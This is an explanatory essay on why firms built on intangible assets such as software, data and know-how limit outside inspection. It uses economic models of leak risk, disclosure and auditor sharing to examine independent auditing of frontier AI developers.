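# Why intangible-asset firms resist external verification, and what that means for AI auditing

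## What is an intangible asset, and what would an outsider verify?

An intangible asset is something of lasting economic value without physical form, such as software, data, a design or know-how. Firms that depend on such assets often limit what outsiders may inspect, because someone who has seen the asset may be able to use it or pass it on. That worry can be well founded, but a firm can also use it as an excuse to hide a fault, and outsiders may not be able to tell which is the case.

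The problem now affects companies that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. These companies make claims about safety and security that customers, insurers and governments cannot check themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check the claims using non-public information. How much a company can safely show auditors depends on what it owns and how easily that could leak. Courts, lenders and advertisers faced the same difficulty with secret software well before AI developers did.

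### How much of business investment is intangible

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, estimates intangible investment each year with Luiss Business School. WIPO's *World Intangible Investment Highlights* (2026) puts it at over $10 trillion in 2025 across 29 economies, which account for about 57 percent of world GDP and do not include China. Intangible investment equaled 12.8 percent of these economies' GDP and tangible investment 11.8 percent, so intangibles made up about 52 percent of the two combined. In the United States, the figures were 15.6 and 10.3 percent, so the intangible share was about 60 percent.

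These shares depend heavily on what counts as investment. WIPO counts spending on brands, design and the way a firm organises its work, most of which national accounts do not treat as investment. As a result, about 62 percent of the intangible total falls outside official statistics. If only the intangibles in official statistics were counted, their share of all investment would be closer to 30 percent.

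Much of this investment has little to do with secrecy. A brand has value only if customers know it, and anyone who buys a chair can study its design. The argument for keeping outsiders away applies mainly to trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because others do not generally know it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

A much larger figure also circulates, that intangible assets are "90% of the S&P 500", the index of large US companies. It comes from Ocean Tomo, an intellectual-property advisory firm, whose latest figure is 92 percent for the end of 2025, up from 17 percent in 1975. Ocean Tomo subtracts the companies' net tangible assets from their stock-market value and labels the remainder intangible. Its figure therefore measures value on a given day and moves with share prices, whereas WIPO measures a year's spending. If every share in the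 index lost half its price overnight, Ocean Tomo's figure would fall from 92 to 84 percent, even though the companies' assets had not changed.

The remainder also includes things that a spy could not steal. *A Simple Approach to Valuing Intangibles and Rents* (Chiu, Jagannathan and colleagues, 2023) divides the gap between firms' market and book values into the intangibles that firms built with their own spending and a residual. The residual consists of economic rents (profits above what competition would normally leave), the costs of adjusting capacity, and possible mispricing by investors. According to an advocacy wiki's summary of the study, *Chiu, Jagannathan, Lin & Tseng — Valuing Intangibles and Rents*, US public companies outside finance had a market value of about $45 trillion in 2020. The residual was about $21 trillion, tangible assets about $14 trillion, intangibles already on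 the books $5.5 trillion, and intangibles the firms had built themselves about $4 trillion. The two kinds of intangibles together made up roughly a fifth of the total.

Economists disagree about how to read the residual. Crouzet and Eberly (*Rents and Intangible Capital*, 2023) warn against treating the gap between valuations and investment as pure rent, since part of the rent comes from the intangibles themselves. Either way, the 92 percent figure is a poor guide to how much a firm could lose by letting an outsider inspect its assets. The investment figures are better because they track what firms paid to create.

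### Four properties

In the book *Capitalism Without Capital*, the economist Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake name four properties that set intangible investments apart from machines and buildings. A magazine article of the same title, written in Haskel's voice, lists them as scalability, sunkenness, spillovers and synergies (Twentyman, 2018).

Scalability means that a firm can use the same asset in many places at once. A review of *Capitalism without Capital* gives the example of software for managing staff, which a company develops once and then runs at every site without additional cost. Crouzet, Eberly and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Intangible Capital*, express the idea as a constraint on production. A firm with K machines has to divide them, so the machines on all its production lines add up to at most K. For an intangible asset of size N, shared between two lines that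 use the amounts N₁ and N₂, their constraint becomes

(N₁^(1/(1−ρ)) + N₂^(1/(1−ρ)))^(1−ρ) ≤ N

Here ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far one use leaves the asset free for another. At ρ = 0 the formula is the ordinary sum, and two equal lines get half of N each. At ρ = ½ each gets about 71 percent of N. As ρ approaches 1, each line gets all of N. The same property can harm an owner whose asset leaks. The rival gets a complete copy, and the owner may not notice because the original is still in place.

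Sunkenness means that the asset has little resale value once the firm has paid for it. Haskel's example is Carillion, a large British construction company that failed in early 2018 with intangibles at 77 percent of its non-cash assets and little else to fall back on. (Haskel blames the mix of those assets and the way Carillion valued them, and does not think intangibles are bad in themselves.)

A spillover is the benefit that rivals get from knowledge another firm paid to create. For example, Apple's launch of the iPhone also created a market for other companies' smartphones.

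Some intangibles are worth more in combination, a property known as synergy. The microwave oven combined the microwave technology of Raytheon, a defence contractor, with Amana's knowledge of kitchen appliances. Synergy affects how dangerous a leak is. A secret training method is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a competing laboratory has all three.

### What a frontier AI company owns

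WIPO uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as its extreme case of an intangible product, with value that "rests entirely on research, data and software". Crouzet and colleagues add that every intangible still needs a storage medium, which may be a computer, a document or a person, and that the medium helps determine who can profit from it. The table sorts a developer's main assets by storage medium. The claims in the third column are illustrations.

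| Asset | Storage medium | A claim an outsider might check | What the checker might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training produces and that govern the model's behaviour | Files on secured servers | The model on sale is the one that passed the safety tests | The model's internals, or a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Training methods | Code, documents, engineers' memory | Safety training took place before release | The order, settings and purpose of each training stage |
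| Training data | Databases | The data contain no private medical records | Sources, filters and proportions |
| Evaluation results | Logs, test questions, scoring rules | The model could not complete a dangerous task | The tests, and the model's failures and near misses |
| Staff knowledge | People | The safety team can stop a release | Interviews, and whatever else comes up in them |

Computing hardware is a large tangible exception. WIPO reports that most AI spending still goes into physical infrastructure such as data centres and chips. An inspector can count chips much as they would count lorries. But to find out what ran on the chips, the inspector needs logs of the company's training runs, which are themselves information.

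### Counting stock and checking a training run

Verification means that someone outside the firm checks whether a claim the firm makes is true. Brundage and colleagues distinguish it from evaluation, which measures a system's properties whether or not anyone has made a claim about them. They note that verification has limited value when the claim is trivial, such as that the company thought about safety before releasing a product.

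Suppose a retailer claims to have 10,000 bicycles in a warehouse. An auditor can check this by counting them and opening a few boxes. The bicycles stay in the warehouse, and knowing what is there would not give even a dishonest auditor a bicycle to sell.

Suppose an AI developer claims that its model's high test score is genuine because the training data contained none of the test questions. Questioning the model gives only indirect evidence. A direct check means searching the data, reading the code that filtered them, and confirming from the logs that the training run used only this dataset. The auditor may then know which sources the developer chose and how it cleaned and mixed them. A competitor would pay for that knowledge, and the auditor now holds a copy of it, which makes the auditor a "storage medium" in the terms of Crouzet and colleagues.

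This contrast has exceptions. A stock count can reveal that a product is selling badly, and an auditor can check some claims about training while seeing very little. For example, the auditor might run a search program over the data and receive only the number of matches. Checking a claim tends to expose the most when the claim is about how the developer did something, since the method may be what the developer is protecting. Later sections discuss how much a leak costs and whether the law can force a firm to take the risk.

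### Four acts that disputes confuse

Take a developer that claims to have removed instructions for making chemical weapons from its training data. A demand that it "open up" could refer to any of four acts:

- Public disclosure, the release of information to everyone, rivals included. The developer posts its filter and its list of sources online.
- Confidential inspection. An auditor, a court or a regulator examines the same material under a duty of secrecy.
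- Publication of a verdict. The auditor announces whether the claim held up.
- Publication of the evidence behind the verdict, such as the samples the auditor drew and the passages the filter missed.

A firm can accept some of these and refuse others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as requiring an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools each year and a public summary of the result. The law therefore combines inspection with a published verdict. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for frontier AI, with the full report going to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version going to everyone else.

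A company that argues against publishing its source code has not yet given a reason to keep an auditor from reading it. People can also disagree about "transparency" while talking about different acts. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word for full public disclosure, but they point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also uses it for information that companies give privately to a regulator.

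The distinction between a verdict and its evidence is less clear than the others. "The filter works" is a verdict with no evidence. "The filter missed 2 percent of a test sample" tells the public more while revealing almost nothing to rivals. Publishing the missed passages would let readers judge the filter for themselves, but it would also release the dangerous text.

### Levels of access

Confidential inspection can be shallow or deep. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) supplies the terms most later literature uses.

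With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs, as an ordinary ChatGPT user does. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes), and lets the auditor train it further.

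Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, source code, documents, logs, internal test results and conversations with staff. It does not come automatically with the other three kinds of access, so an auditor might have every weight and not know what data produced them. Usage varies, and Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access. Separating white-box from outside-the-box access is more useful for studying secrecy, because a firm may be willing to grant only one.

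Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. At least for weights, then, a firm can allow inspection without letting the auditor take the asset away. This arrangement gives less protection to a training method, because an auditor can remember it.

Deep access is only part of what an auditor needs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies access along three dimensions: the model, information about the model, and time. A company could offer generous access to the model and information about it, but make that access nearly worthless by allowing only two days to use it.

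### A test for claims of secrecy

An observer can partly infer what a firm is protecting from which of the four acts it refuses. A trade secret loses value when rivals learn it. Confidential inspection followed by a published verdict need not reveal anything rivals can use, so a firm guarding only a secret should accept both. A defect costs the firm money when customers, courts or regulators find out about it. An auditor could find the defect by inspection, and everyone else would learn of it from the verdict, so a firm hiding one should resist both. An observer learns much less when a firm refuses public disclosure or publication of the raw evidence, because either kind of firm would do that.

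Sometimes the information a firm keeps secret for commercial reasons is also evidence of a defect. If a developer trained its model on material it had no right to use, the list of sources is both commercially valuable and incriminating. The test still gives a usable answer in that case, since the developer could let an auditor check the list for unlicensed material and publish only the finding. A firm's agreement to an inspection also needs careful interpretation, because a firm that picks the auditor and narrows the question can agree to an inspection that was never going to find anything.

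The main weakness is that a firm with no defect may refuse inspection for fear of a leak through the auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that information may spill between AI companies that share an auditor. Even an honest auditor who learns a better method at one company will still know it when inspecting the next. Privacy law and export controls can also limit what a company may show. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse conclusions only when a company refuses access "without adequate justification", and a real danger of leaks could qualify.

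A refusal alone is therefore weak evidence. It is stronger evidence when the firm also refuses terms that would prevent leaks, such as work on its own premises, an auditor who doesn't work for its competitors, or analysis tools that return only the answer.

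## What does a firm lose by showing a secret to an auditor?

A firm that shows a secret to an auditor can still use it, but one more person now knows it and might pass it to a rival. The firm therefore takes on a risk, and the size of that risk depends on how much the secret is worth, how many people see it and how quickly it becomes outdated.

### Arrow's paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a related problem with selling information in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He wrote that a buyer cannot know the value of information until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Suppose an engineer has found a way to train AI models with half the usual computing power, and offers to sell the method to a company. The company will not pay before it knows what the method is, but if the engineer explains it, the company can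 use it without paying. Even a sale is risky, because the buyer can copy the method cheaply and resell it.

Arrow considered two partial solutions. The seller can keep legal rights over how the information is used, so that showing it does no harm. But legal protection is limited, because an item of information is hard to define precisely, using it tends to reveal it, and employees take it to new jobs. Alternatively, the buyer can pay without seeing the information first, based on what similar information has been worth in the past.

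An auditor faces the same obstacle as the buyer. To confirm how a developer trained its model, the auditor must look at the method, and then knows it. Relying on past averages doesn't help, because assuming that one developer's data filter works about as well as everyone else's verifies nothing about that filter.

In other ways, a developer risks less by showing a method to an auditor than to a buyer. The auditor has no AI business in which to use the method, so the developer loses only if it reaches someone else, through a stolen laptop, a change of job or a conversation with the next client. The auditor may also need to see less. A buyer usually has to see most of the method to judge what it is worth, whereas an auditor may only have to find out whether one step took place.

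But the developer's reward is less certain than that of someone selling information, who is paid if the buyer is satisfied. The developer benefits from an audit only if customers, insurers or regulators treat it better because of the verdict. The next section discusses whether that is enough to make a firm volunteer.

### The expected loss

Let L be the amount the firm would lose if its rivals learned the secret, p the chance that any one inspector leaks it, and n the number of inspectors. Each inspector keeps the secret with probability 1 − p. If they act independently, all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A second leak does no further damage, which makes the expected loss

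L × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

As a hypothetical example, if the secret is worth $2 billion and each inspector has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it, the firm's expected loss is about $20 million with ten inspectors and about $6 million with three. When p is this small, the formula is close to L × n × p, so each extra inspector adds about $2 million.

Cutting the team from ten to three therefore saves about $14 million. The firm would save the same amount by keeping all ten and reducing p from 0.1 to 0.03 percent, perhaps by having the auditors work on the firm's own computers. A firm that says it can accept only a tiny team because of secrecy should be able to explain why tighter controls on a larger team would not be enough.

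The count n includes everyone who sees the secret over its useful life. If five customers and insurers each send their own team of ten inspectors, n is 50 and the expected loss rises to about $98 million. If all five accept a report from one team of ten, the expected loss stays at $20 million.

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows well because an auditor who leaks has strong reason to hide it. At p = 1 percent, ten inspectors would cost $191 million. The formula also assumes that inspectors leak independently. If they all keep their notes on one server, a single break-in exposes everything, and using fewer inspectors does little to prevent that.

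The loss an inspection adds also depends on how many employees already know the secret. Suppose 500 do, and each is as likely to leak it as an inspector. The chance that none of them leaks it is only about 61 percent. Ten inspectors then add about $12 million to the expected loss instead of $20 million, because in the other cases the secret gets out anyway. A company that limits a method to a few staff therefore has a better argument against inspection than one where most engineers know it.

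### Secrets that go stale

So far L has stayed fixed, but most technical secrets lose value as rivals catch up or the firm replaces its own method. A simple assumption is that the value halves over a fixed period h, so that after a time t it is

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(−t/h)

With a starting value L₀ of $2 billion, p = 0.1 percent and an invented half-life of six months, the expected loss from showing the secret falls as follows.

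| Inspectors | Shown now | Shown after 6 months | Shown after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| 10 | $20 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| 100 | $190 million | $95 million | $48 million |

Delay matters more for publication than for inspection, because an inspector may never leak a secret, while publication reveals it to every rival. If an audit report contains a technical detail worth $50 million to competitors today, publishing it now costs the firm $50 million. Publishing it a year later costs $12.5 million, assuming the same six-month half-life.

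A late inspection is much less useful to the public, who need to know about a model while people are using it. A firm and an auditor can agree that the auditor will inspect the model and give a verdict now, but release the sensitive part of the evidence later. Likewise, limits on the jobs an evaluator may take after seeing a secret need to last only as long as the secret has value.

### Do firms act on this fear?

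Firms worry about what they reveal in public. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing, which asked managers how often each method of protecting their innovations had worked. On average, managers said secrecy had worked for 51 percent of their new products and patents for 35 percent. For new production processes, which outsiders find harder to observe, the averages were 51 percent for secrecy and 23 percent for patents.

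A patent gives its owner an exclusive right to an invention but requires the owner to publish it. Cohen and colleagues asked laboratories why they had chosen not to patent their most recent unpatented invention, and 24 percent gave disclosure as the main reason. One chemical company executive asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?"

The survey is old and covers manufacturers, not software firms. It also counts innovations without weighting them by value, so a few very valuable patents could matter more than the averages suggest. Being first to market scored 53 percent for products, about the same as secrecy, so a firm that expects to stay ahead has less to fear from a leak.

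*The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency* (Glaeser, 2018) tested whether secrecy changes what firms reveal. It measured firms' reliance on trade secrets from their annual reports and later lawsuits, and also used the fact that US states passed the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law, at different times. Firms that came to rely more on trade secrets disclosed less proprietary information and volunteered more information of other kinds, but became less transparent overall. A longer report is therefore poor evidence that a company has become more open.

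Li, Lin and Zhang (2018) found a similar result in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*. They studied a legal doctrine that lets courts stop an employee from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably expose the old employer's secrets. After state courts adopted the doctrine, firms disclosed less about their customers' identities. This fits the example of the 500 employees, since a firm gains more from keeping a secret out of its disclosures when its staff cannot take it to a rival.

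All of this concerns disclosure to the public. An investment bank is more like an auditor, because it sees a company's confidential plans when it helps the company sell shares or bonds. Asker and Ljungqvist (2010), in *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets*, found that firms avoid sharing an investment bank with others in their industry, but only when the firms compete.

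Asker and Ljungqvist's main test used mergers between banks, which can leave two rivals with the same bank through no choice of their own. The 2008 working-paper version counted 18 share issues by large US firms whose bank had merged with the bank of a top-three firm in the same industry. The issuer changed banks in 17 of them. By comparison, 63 percent of issuers changed when their bank had merged with one that had no such client, and 50 percent changed when there had been no merger. The sample of 18 is small, and the contrast was weaker for bond issues, where the issuer changed banks in 86 percent of 14 cases, against 62 and 63 percent in the same two comparison groups.

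Firms might have left for other reasons. A bank could be too busy to serve two clients well, or could side with one of them in a takeover. To separate these explanations, Asker and Ljungqvist looked at industries the government opened to competition, such as airlines and trucking. The other explanations should apply equally before and after deregulation, but a leak hurts only if the other firm is a competitor. Before deregulation, a bank's work for another large firm in the industry made no measurable difference to its chance of leading a share issue. Afterwards, work for a top-three rival cut that chance by about a third. Banks were also more exclusive in industries that depended more on intangibles.

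In 1990 the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited both Coca-Cola and PepsiCo, and gave up PepsiCo, apparently at Coca-Cola's request. Daniel Aobdia's dissertation, *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, used mergers of large audit firms and the collapse of one, Arthur Andersen, to test whether rivals across industries avoid sharing an auditor. It found that rivals were reluctant to share one, and that more secretive manufacturers were more reluctant.

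The dissertation also gives evidence that the fear is reasonable. Firms that shared an auditor made more similar decisions about investment, research and advertising than firms that didn't. Aobdia used Andersen's collapse, which cut the links between its clients, to show that the shared auditor was the cause. Patent citations suggest that technical knowledge may also pass between clients. Some of what passes between them could be ordinary good practice that auditors pick up and recommend, which is harder to object to than the theft of a secret.

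Kleppe (2020), in *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance*, found that companies saw significant operational benefits after hiring an auditor whom a competitor had recently dismissed. Buyers gain a similar advantage in takeovers. *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2016) found that buyer and target had the same auditor in nearly a quarter of public acquisitions, and that these deals had lower premiums, mainly when both companies used the same office of the audit firm.

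Kang, Lennox and Pandey, in *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, found that rivals worried about leaks avoid sharing an audit partner, who leads the audit, but do not avoid sharing an office. This suggests that companies have some trust in audit firms to keep their teams apart. When leaks were not a concern, sharing a partner was associated with lower fees and fewer accounting errors, so keeping auditors separate has drawbacks.

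George Mason University's *The 'Big Three' asset managers use auditor-sharing for portfolio management* (2026) describes a study by Young Hoon Kim of nearly five million yearly pairings of US companies in the same industry. Pairs with a common investor were 4.2 percent more likely to use the same auditor. Kim's explanation is that a shared auditor has more to lose from a mistake and makes the companies easier to compare. Another reason may be that an investor with shares in both companies loses less when a secret passes from one to the other.

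Companies in these studies objected to a particular bank or auditor and switched to another. They kept selling shares and having their accounts audited, though the law requires public companies to have an audit. A firm worried only about leaks should likewise object to an AI auditor who also works for its competitors, and accept one who doesn't.

### The firm's loss and society's loss

A leak can cost a firm $2 billion without costing society as much. Suppose rivals learn a cheaper way to run AI models from the leak, and prices fall. The firm loses $2 billion in profit, while its customers pay $1.7 billion less and its rivals earn $0.5 billion more. In this example, whose figures are again invented, everyone else gains a total of $2.2 billion, which is more than the firm loses. Rivals also save the cost of discovering the method themselves.

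Arrow argued that once information exists, society benefits most if everyone can have it for the cost of passing it on, because one firm's use leaves just as much for others. A firm that keeps the information secret or charges for it leaves some of that benefit unused. Firms will therefore tend to allow less inspection than would be best for society, even when they estimate their own risk honestly.

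One reply is that the method exists only because someone expected to profit from it. Arrow himself noted that free distribution makes the best use of an invention but gives no incentive to invest in research. Even without leaks, he expected private firms to invest too little in research, with the largest shortfall in basic research.

The reply is sound, but how much it matters depends on p. If each of ten inspectors has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the secret, the chance of a leak is about 1 percent, and the expected return on the secret falls by about 1 percent. That is unlikely to stop a research project. If p is 1 percent, the expected return falls by nearly 10 percent, and a developer that expected to lose that much on every method it showed might well do less research.

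The other reply applies only to technology that can do harm. A leaked soft drink recipe helps competitors and their customers, but a leaked AI model might also help criminals. The research group Epoch AI gives a recent example in *Open-weight models*, its page on models whose weights anyone can download. In an October 2026 report, one such model, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. If the weights of a more capable closed model leaked, the damage to the public could exceed the firm's loss.

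This argument is strongest for weights and details such as dangerous test answers. It is weak for a training schedule that only makes a model cheaper, and weaker still for a safety team's meeting notes. It also supports inspection under strict controls, because the public has a particular interest in knowing whether a dangerous model is secure. How much danger a leak adds depends on how soon a freely available model will have the same abilities. If that is three months away, the leak brings the danger forward by three months.

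### How long does an AI secret stay valuable?

The gap between leading and following models gives a rough idea of what a firm could lose. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a combined benchmark index an open-weight model matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight models were two to six months behind when they came out.

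Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index, up from three months in an earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete and finds a gap of about 4.4 months.

As a rough calculation, if we treat Raschka's two figures as half-lives, a secret worth $2 billion today would be worth about $130 million after a year with a half-life of 93 days, or about $480 million with a half-life of 177 days. The expected loss from ten inspectors would fall from $20 million to between $1 million and $5 million.

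But treating a lag as a half-life is only an assumption, and a secret could last longer. Lags are based on test scores, which a follower can match using a different method. If that method took twice the computing power, the leader's method would still be worth a great deal to the follower.

Measuring from a model's release can also understate how far behind a follower is. Raschka dates each score from the release of a public model, and notes that laboratories may have reached it earlier with private ones. If a developer used a new method for four months before releasing the model, a follower that matches the model three months after release is seven months behind the developer's first use of the method.

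The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with unpublished questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests may understate the gap.

These figures also leave out the rivals that a leading developer probably worries about most, other closed laboratories, because they compare closed models only with open-weight ones. A closed rival might be weeks behind or already ahead. If it is ahead, the secret may be worth little to it.

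Finally, some of a company's assets lose their value faster than others. A record of which data sources worked may be useful for several generations of models, while the settings for one training run may be obsolete when the next begins. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A competitor that copied a laboratory's training code would still lack its users.

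A developer that wants to keep a training method out of a public report for six months can reasonably cite these lags. A request for a year is plausible if the developer used the method privately well before release. To withhold it permanently, the developer would need a different reason, such as evidence that the method would help someone build a weapon.

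## When would a firm choose to be verified, and what does refusal signal?

An inspection carries some risk of a leak, so a firm will volunteer only if customers, lenders or insurers treat it better afterwards. Two economics papers from 1981 show that under ideal conditions this reward leads every firm except the worst to volunteer. Real conditions are less than ideal in several ways, and each gives sound firms a reason to refuse too.

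### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Each box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller cannot lie, but may say nothing or make a vague statement such as "at least three". If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have earned more by saying so. For the same reason, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

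With many sellers, disclosure spreads in steps. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* describes students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with 3.8 or more show their grades, an employer will assume that the others average 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by showing their grades. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 have a reason to show theirs. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain.

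*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but cannot misreport it. The buyer, with "extreme skepticism", assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. If AI developers were in this position, nobody would need to force them to accept an audit, because buyers would assume that a developer who refused was hiding something unfavourable.

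Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to see only some of the results, so the salesman shows the best ones. If a developer ran 40 safety tests on a mediocre model, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and reported only the top five, those five would average about 93. Milgrom's buyer would not be fooled if he knew there were 40 tests, because he would assume that the other 35 scores were no better than the worst of the five. The full unraveling result likewise depends on the buyer being able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Customers can rarely check that, but an auditor with access to the developer's logs can, and the number of tests would be of little use to competitors.

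### When verification has a cost

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the argument. The cost could be an auditor's fee or a proprietary cost, which is what a firm loses when information it reveals helps competitors.

Smith gives a simple version of the model. Let a product's quality v lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and let v also be the price buyers would pay if they knew the quality. A firm that reveals its quality receives v and pays the cost c. If every firm below a threshold t stays silent, the silent firms have an average quality of t/2, and buyers will pay any silent firm that much. A firm therefore reveals its quality when

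v − c ≥ t/2

A firm exactly at the threshold has v = t and gains nothing either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives

t = 2c

A cost of 0.2 keeps 40 percent of firms silent, and a cost of 0.05 keeps 10 percent silent. To see what a buyer can learn from silence, we can define a product as defective if its quality is below 0.1, which makes 10 percent of all products defective.

| Cost c | Firms that stay silent | Average quality of silent firms | Share of silent firms with a defect |
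|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.05 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 10% |

In this example, when verification is cheap, every firm that declines it has a defective product. At a cost of 0.2, three out of four firms that decline have a sound product, though none has a very good one. At a cost of 0.5, no firm volunteers, so the buyer learns nothing from a refusal.

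Verification costs a firm far more if it has to publish its secret than if it only has to show it to an auditor. In the earlier example of a $2 billion secret, showing it to ten inspectors creates an expected loss of about $20 million. If the best product would earn its maker $10 billion more than the worst, publishing the secret costs 0.2 on the model's scale, and 40 percent of firms would refuse. Confidential inspection costs 0.002, and only 0.4 percent would refuse, all of them with defects. Even if the inspectors were ten times as likely to leak the secret, only about 4 percent of firms would refuse, and all of those would have defects too.

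These figures support the test for claims of secrecy, but they depend on how much firms can gain from a good verdict. If the best product earned only $200 million more than the worst, the same $20 million risk would be a cost of 0.1, and a fifth of firms would refuse. Half of the firms that refused would be sound.

The model also gives every firm the same cost. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) considers firms whose disclosure costs rise with how much they know that outsiders don't. A laboratory with an unusually good training method might be one. If so, some of the best firms could stay silent, and a buyer who relied on the table would judge them too harshly.

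Smith points out that firms would be better off if they could all commit to staying silent. When c is 0.2, 60 percent of firms pay it, which averages 0.12 across all firms. The average price stays at 0.5, because buyers pay the good firms more and the silent ones less, so the firms as a group gain nothing for what they spend. (Customers may still benefit, since they can choose better products, and competitors may learn something useful.) Firms with sound products thus have a reason to oppose the creation of an audit scheme, so opposing one is weaker evidence of a defect than refusing to use one that already exists.

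### Firms that never ran the test

Unraveling also requires buyers to know that the firm has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that competitors could not use. One explanation, which Smith sets out, is that some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and look like one of them.

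Let u be the chance that a firm has no test result. Firms without a result have an average quality of ½. Of the firms with a result, a share t fall below the threshold and stay silent, with an average quality of t/2. Revealing a result costs nothing here, so the firm at the threshold must be worth exactly what buyers pay a silent firm:

t = (u × ½ + (1 − u) × t × t/2) / (u + (1 − u) × t)

The solution is t = √u / (1 + √u). If buyers think that a quarter of firms have no result, t is one third. Half of the silent firms then have no result, and the other half are hiding a bad one. Buyers pay ⅓ for any silent firm's product, although the products with bad results are worth only ⅙ on average. If 1 percent of firms have no result, the threshold falls to 0.09. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar effect, in which a seller with a bad result can stay silent and let buyers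 think that the test was inconclusive.

In Dye's account, firms lack information by chance, but a firm can also avoid running a test. Whether avoiding one benefits the firm depends on what it expects to find. In the example where u is a quarter, an untested firm gets ⅓. A firm with no reason to expect trouble therefore gains from any cheap test. It could test in secret and reveal only a result above ⅓, which would bring it an average of 0.56. Even if it had to publish whatever it found, it could expect 0.5.

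A firm that avoids a cheap test therefore probably has another reason. Its managers may already suspect a bad result, or they may not want to know, perhaps because a bad result would force them to delay a release or give plaintiffs a damaging document. A developer that has never tested whether its model can help someone make a chemical weapon can truthfully say it has no evidence of the danger.

One remedy is to tell outsiders which tests a firm has run. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has received information. An auditor could publish only a list of the tests a developer ran, and customers could then ask about the results.

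### Audits before the law required them

Long before governments required audits, many companies paid for them. Jensen and Meckling (1976) explain why with the example of an owner who borrows money. He can then switch to a riskier project, keeping most of the gains if it succeeds and leaving lenders with much of the loss if it fails. Lenders expect this and offer less money, so the owner is worse off even if he never intended to switch.

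Suppose the firm is worth $100 million with the safe project and $90 million with the risky one. If the owner can spend $3 million on a convincing guarantee that he will choose the safe project, he ends up $7 million better off. Jensen and Meckling call such spending a bonding cost, and one of their examples is paying an "independent outside auditor" to confirm the firm's reports.

Watts and Zimmerman (1983), in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, looked for historical evidence of this demand, from English merchant guilds of the eleventh century to the creation of the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, searched the annual reports of 1,528 US public companies and found that fewer than 30 percent hired an auditor in 1900, compared with about 80 percent in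 1933. The legal requirement that followed in 1934 raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

Many listed British companies also had professional accountants audit their books decades before 1947, when the law first required companies to use qualified auditors. Edwards and West (2021), in *The Problematical Nature of Auditor Independence*, report that in 1886 professional accountants examined the books of 77 percent of listed companies with known auditors.

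Companies adopted some of these audits for reasons other than winning investors' trust. The New York Stock Exchange began asking listing companies to commit to annual audits in 1932, so some of the last companies to adopt them did so under pressure. Edwards and West found that directors in nineteenth-century Britain often used a more extensive "continuous audit" to monitor their own employees.

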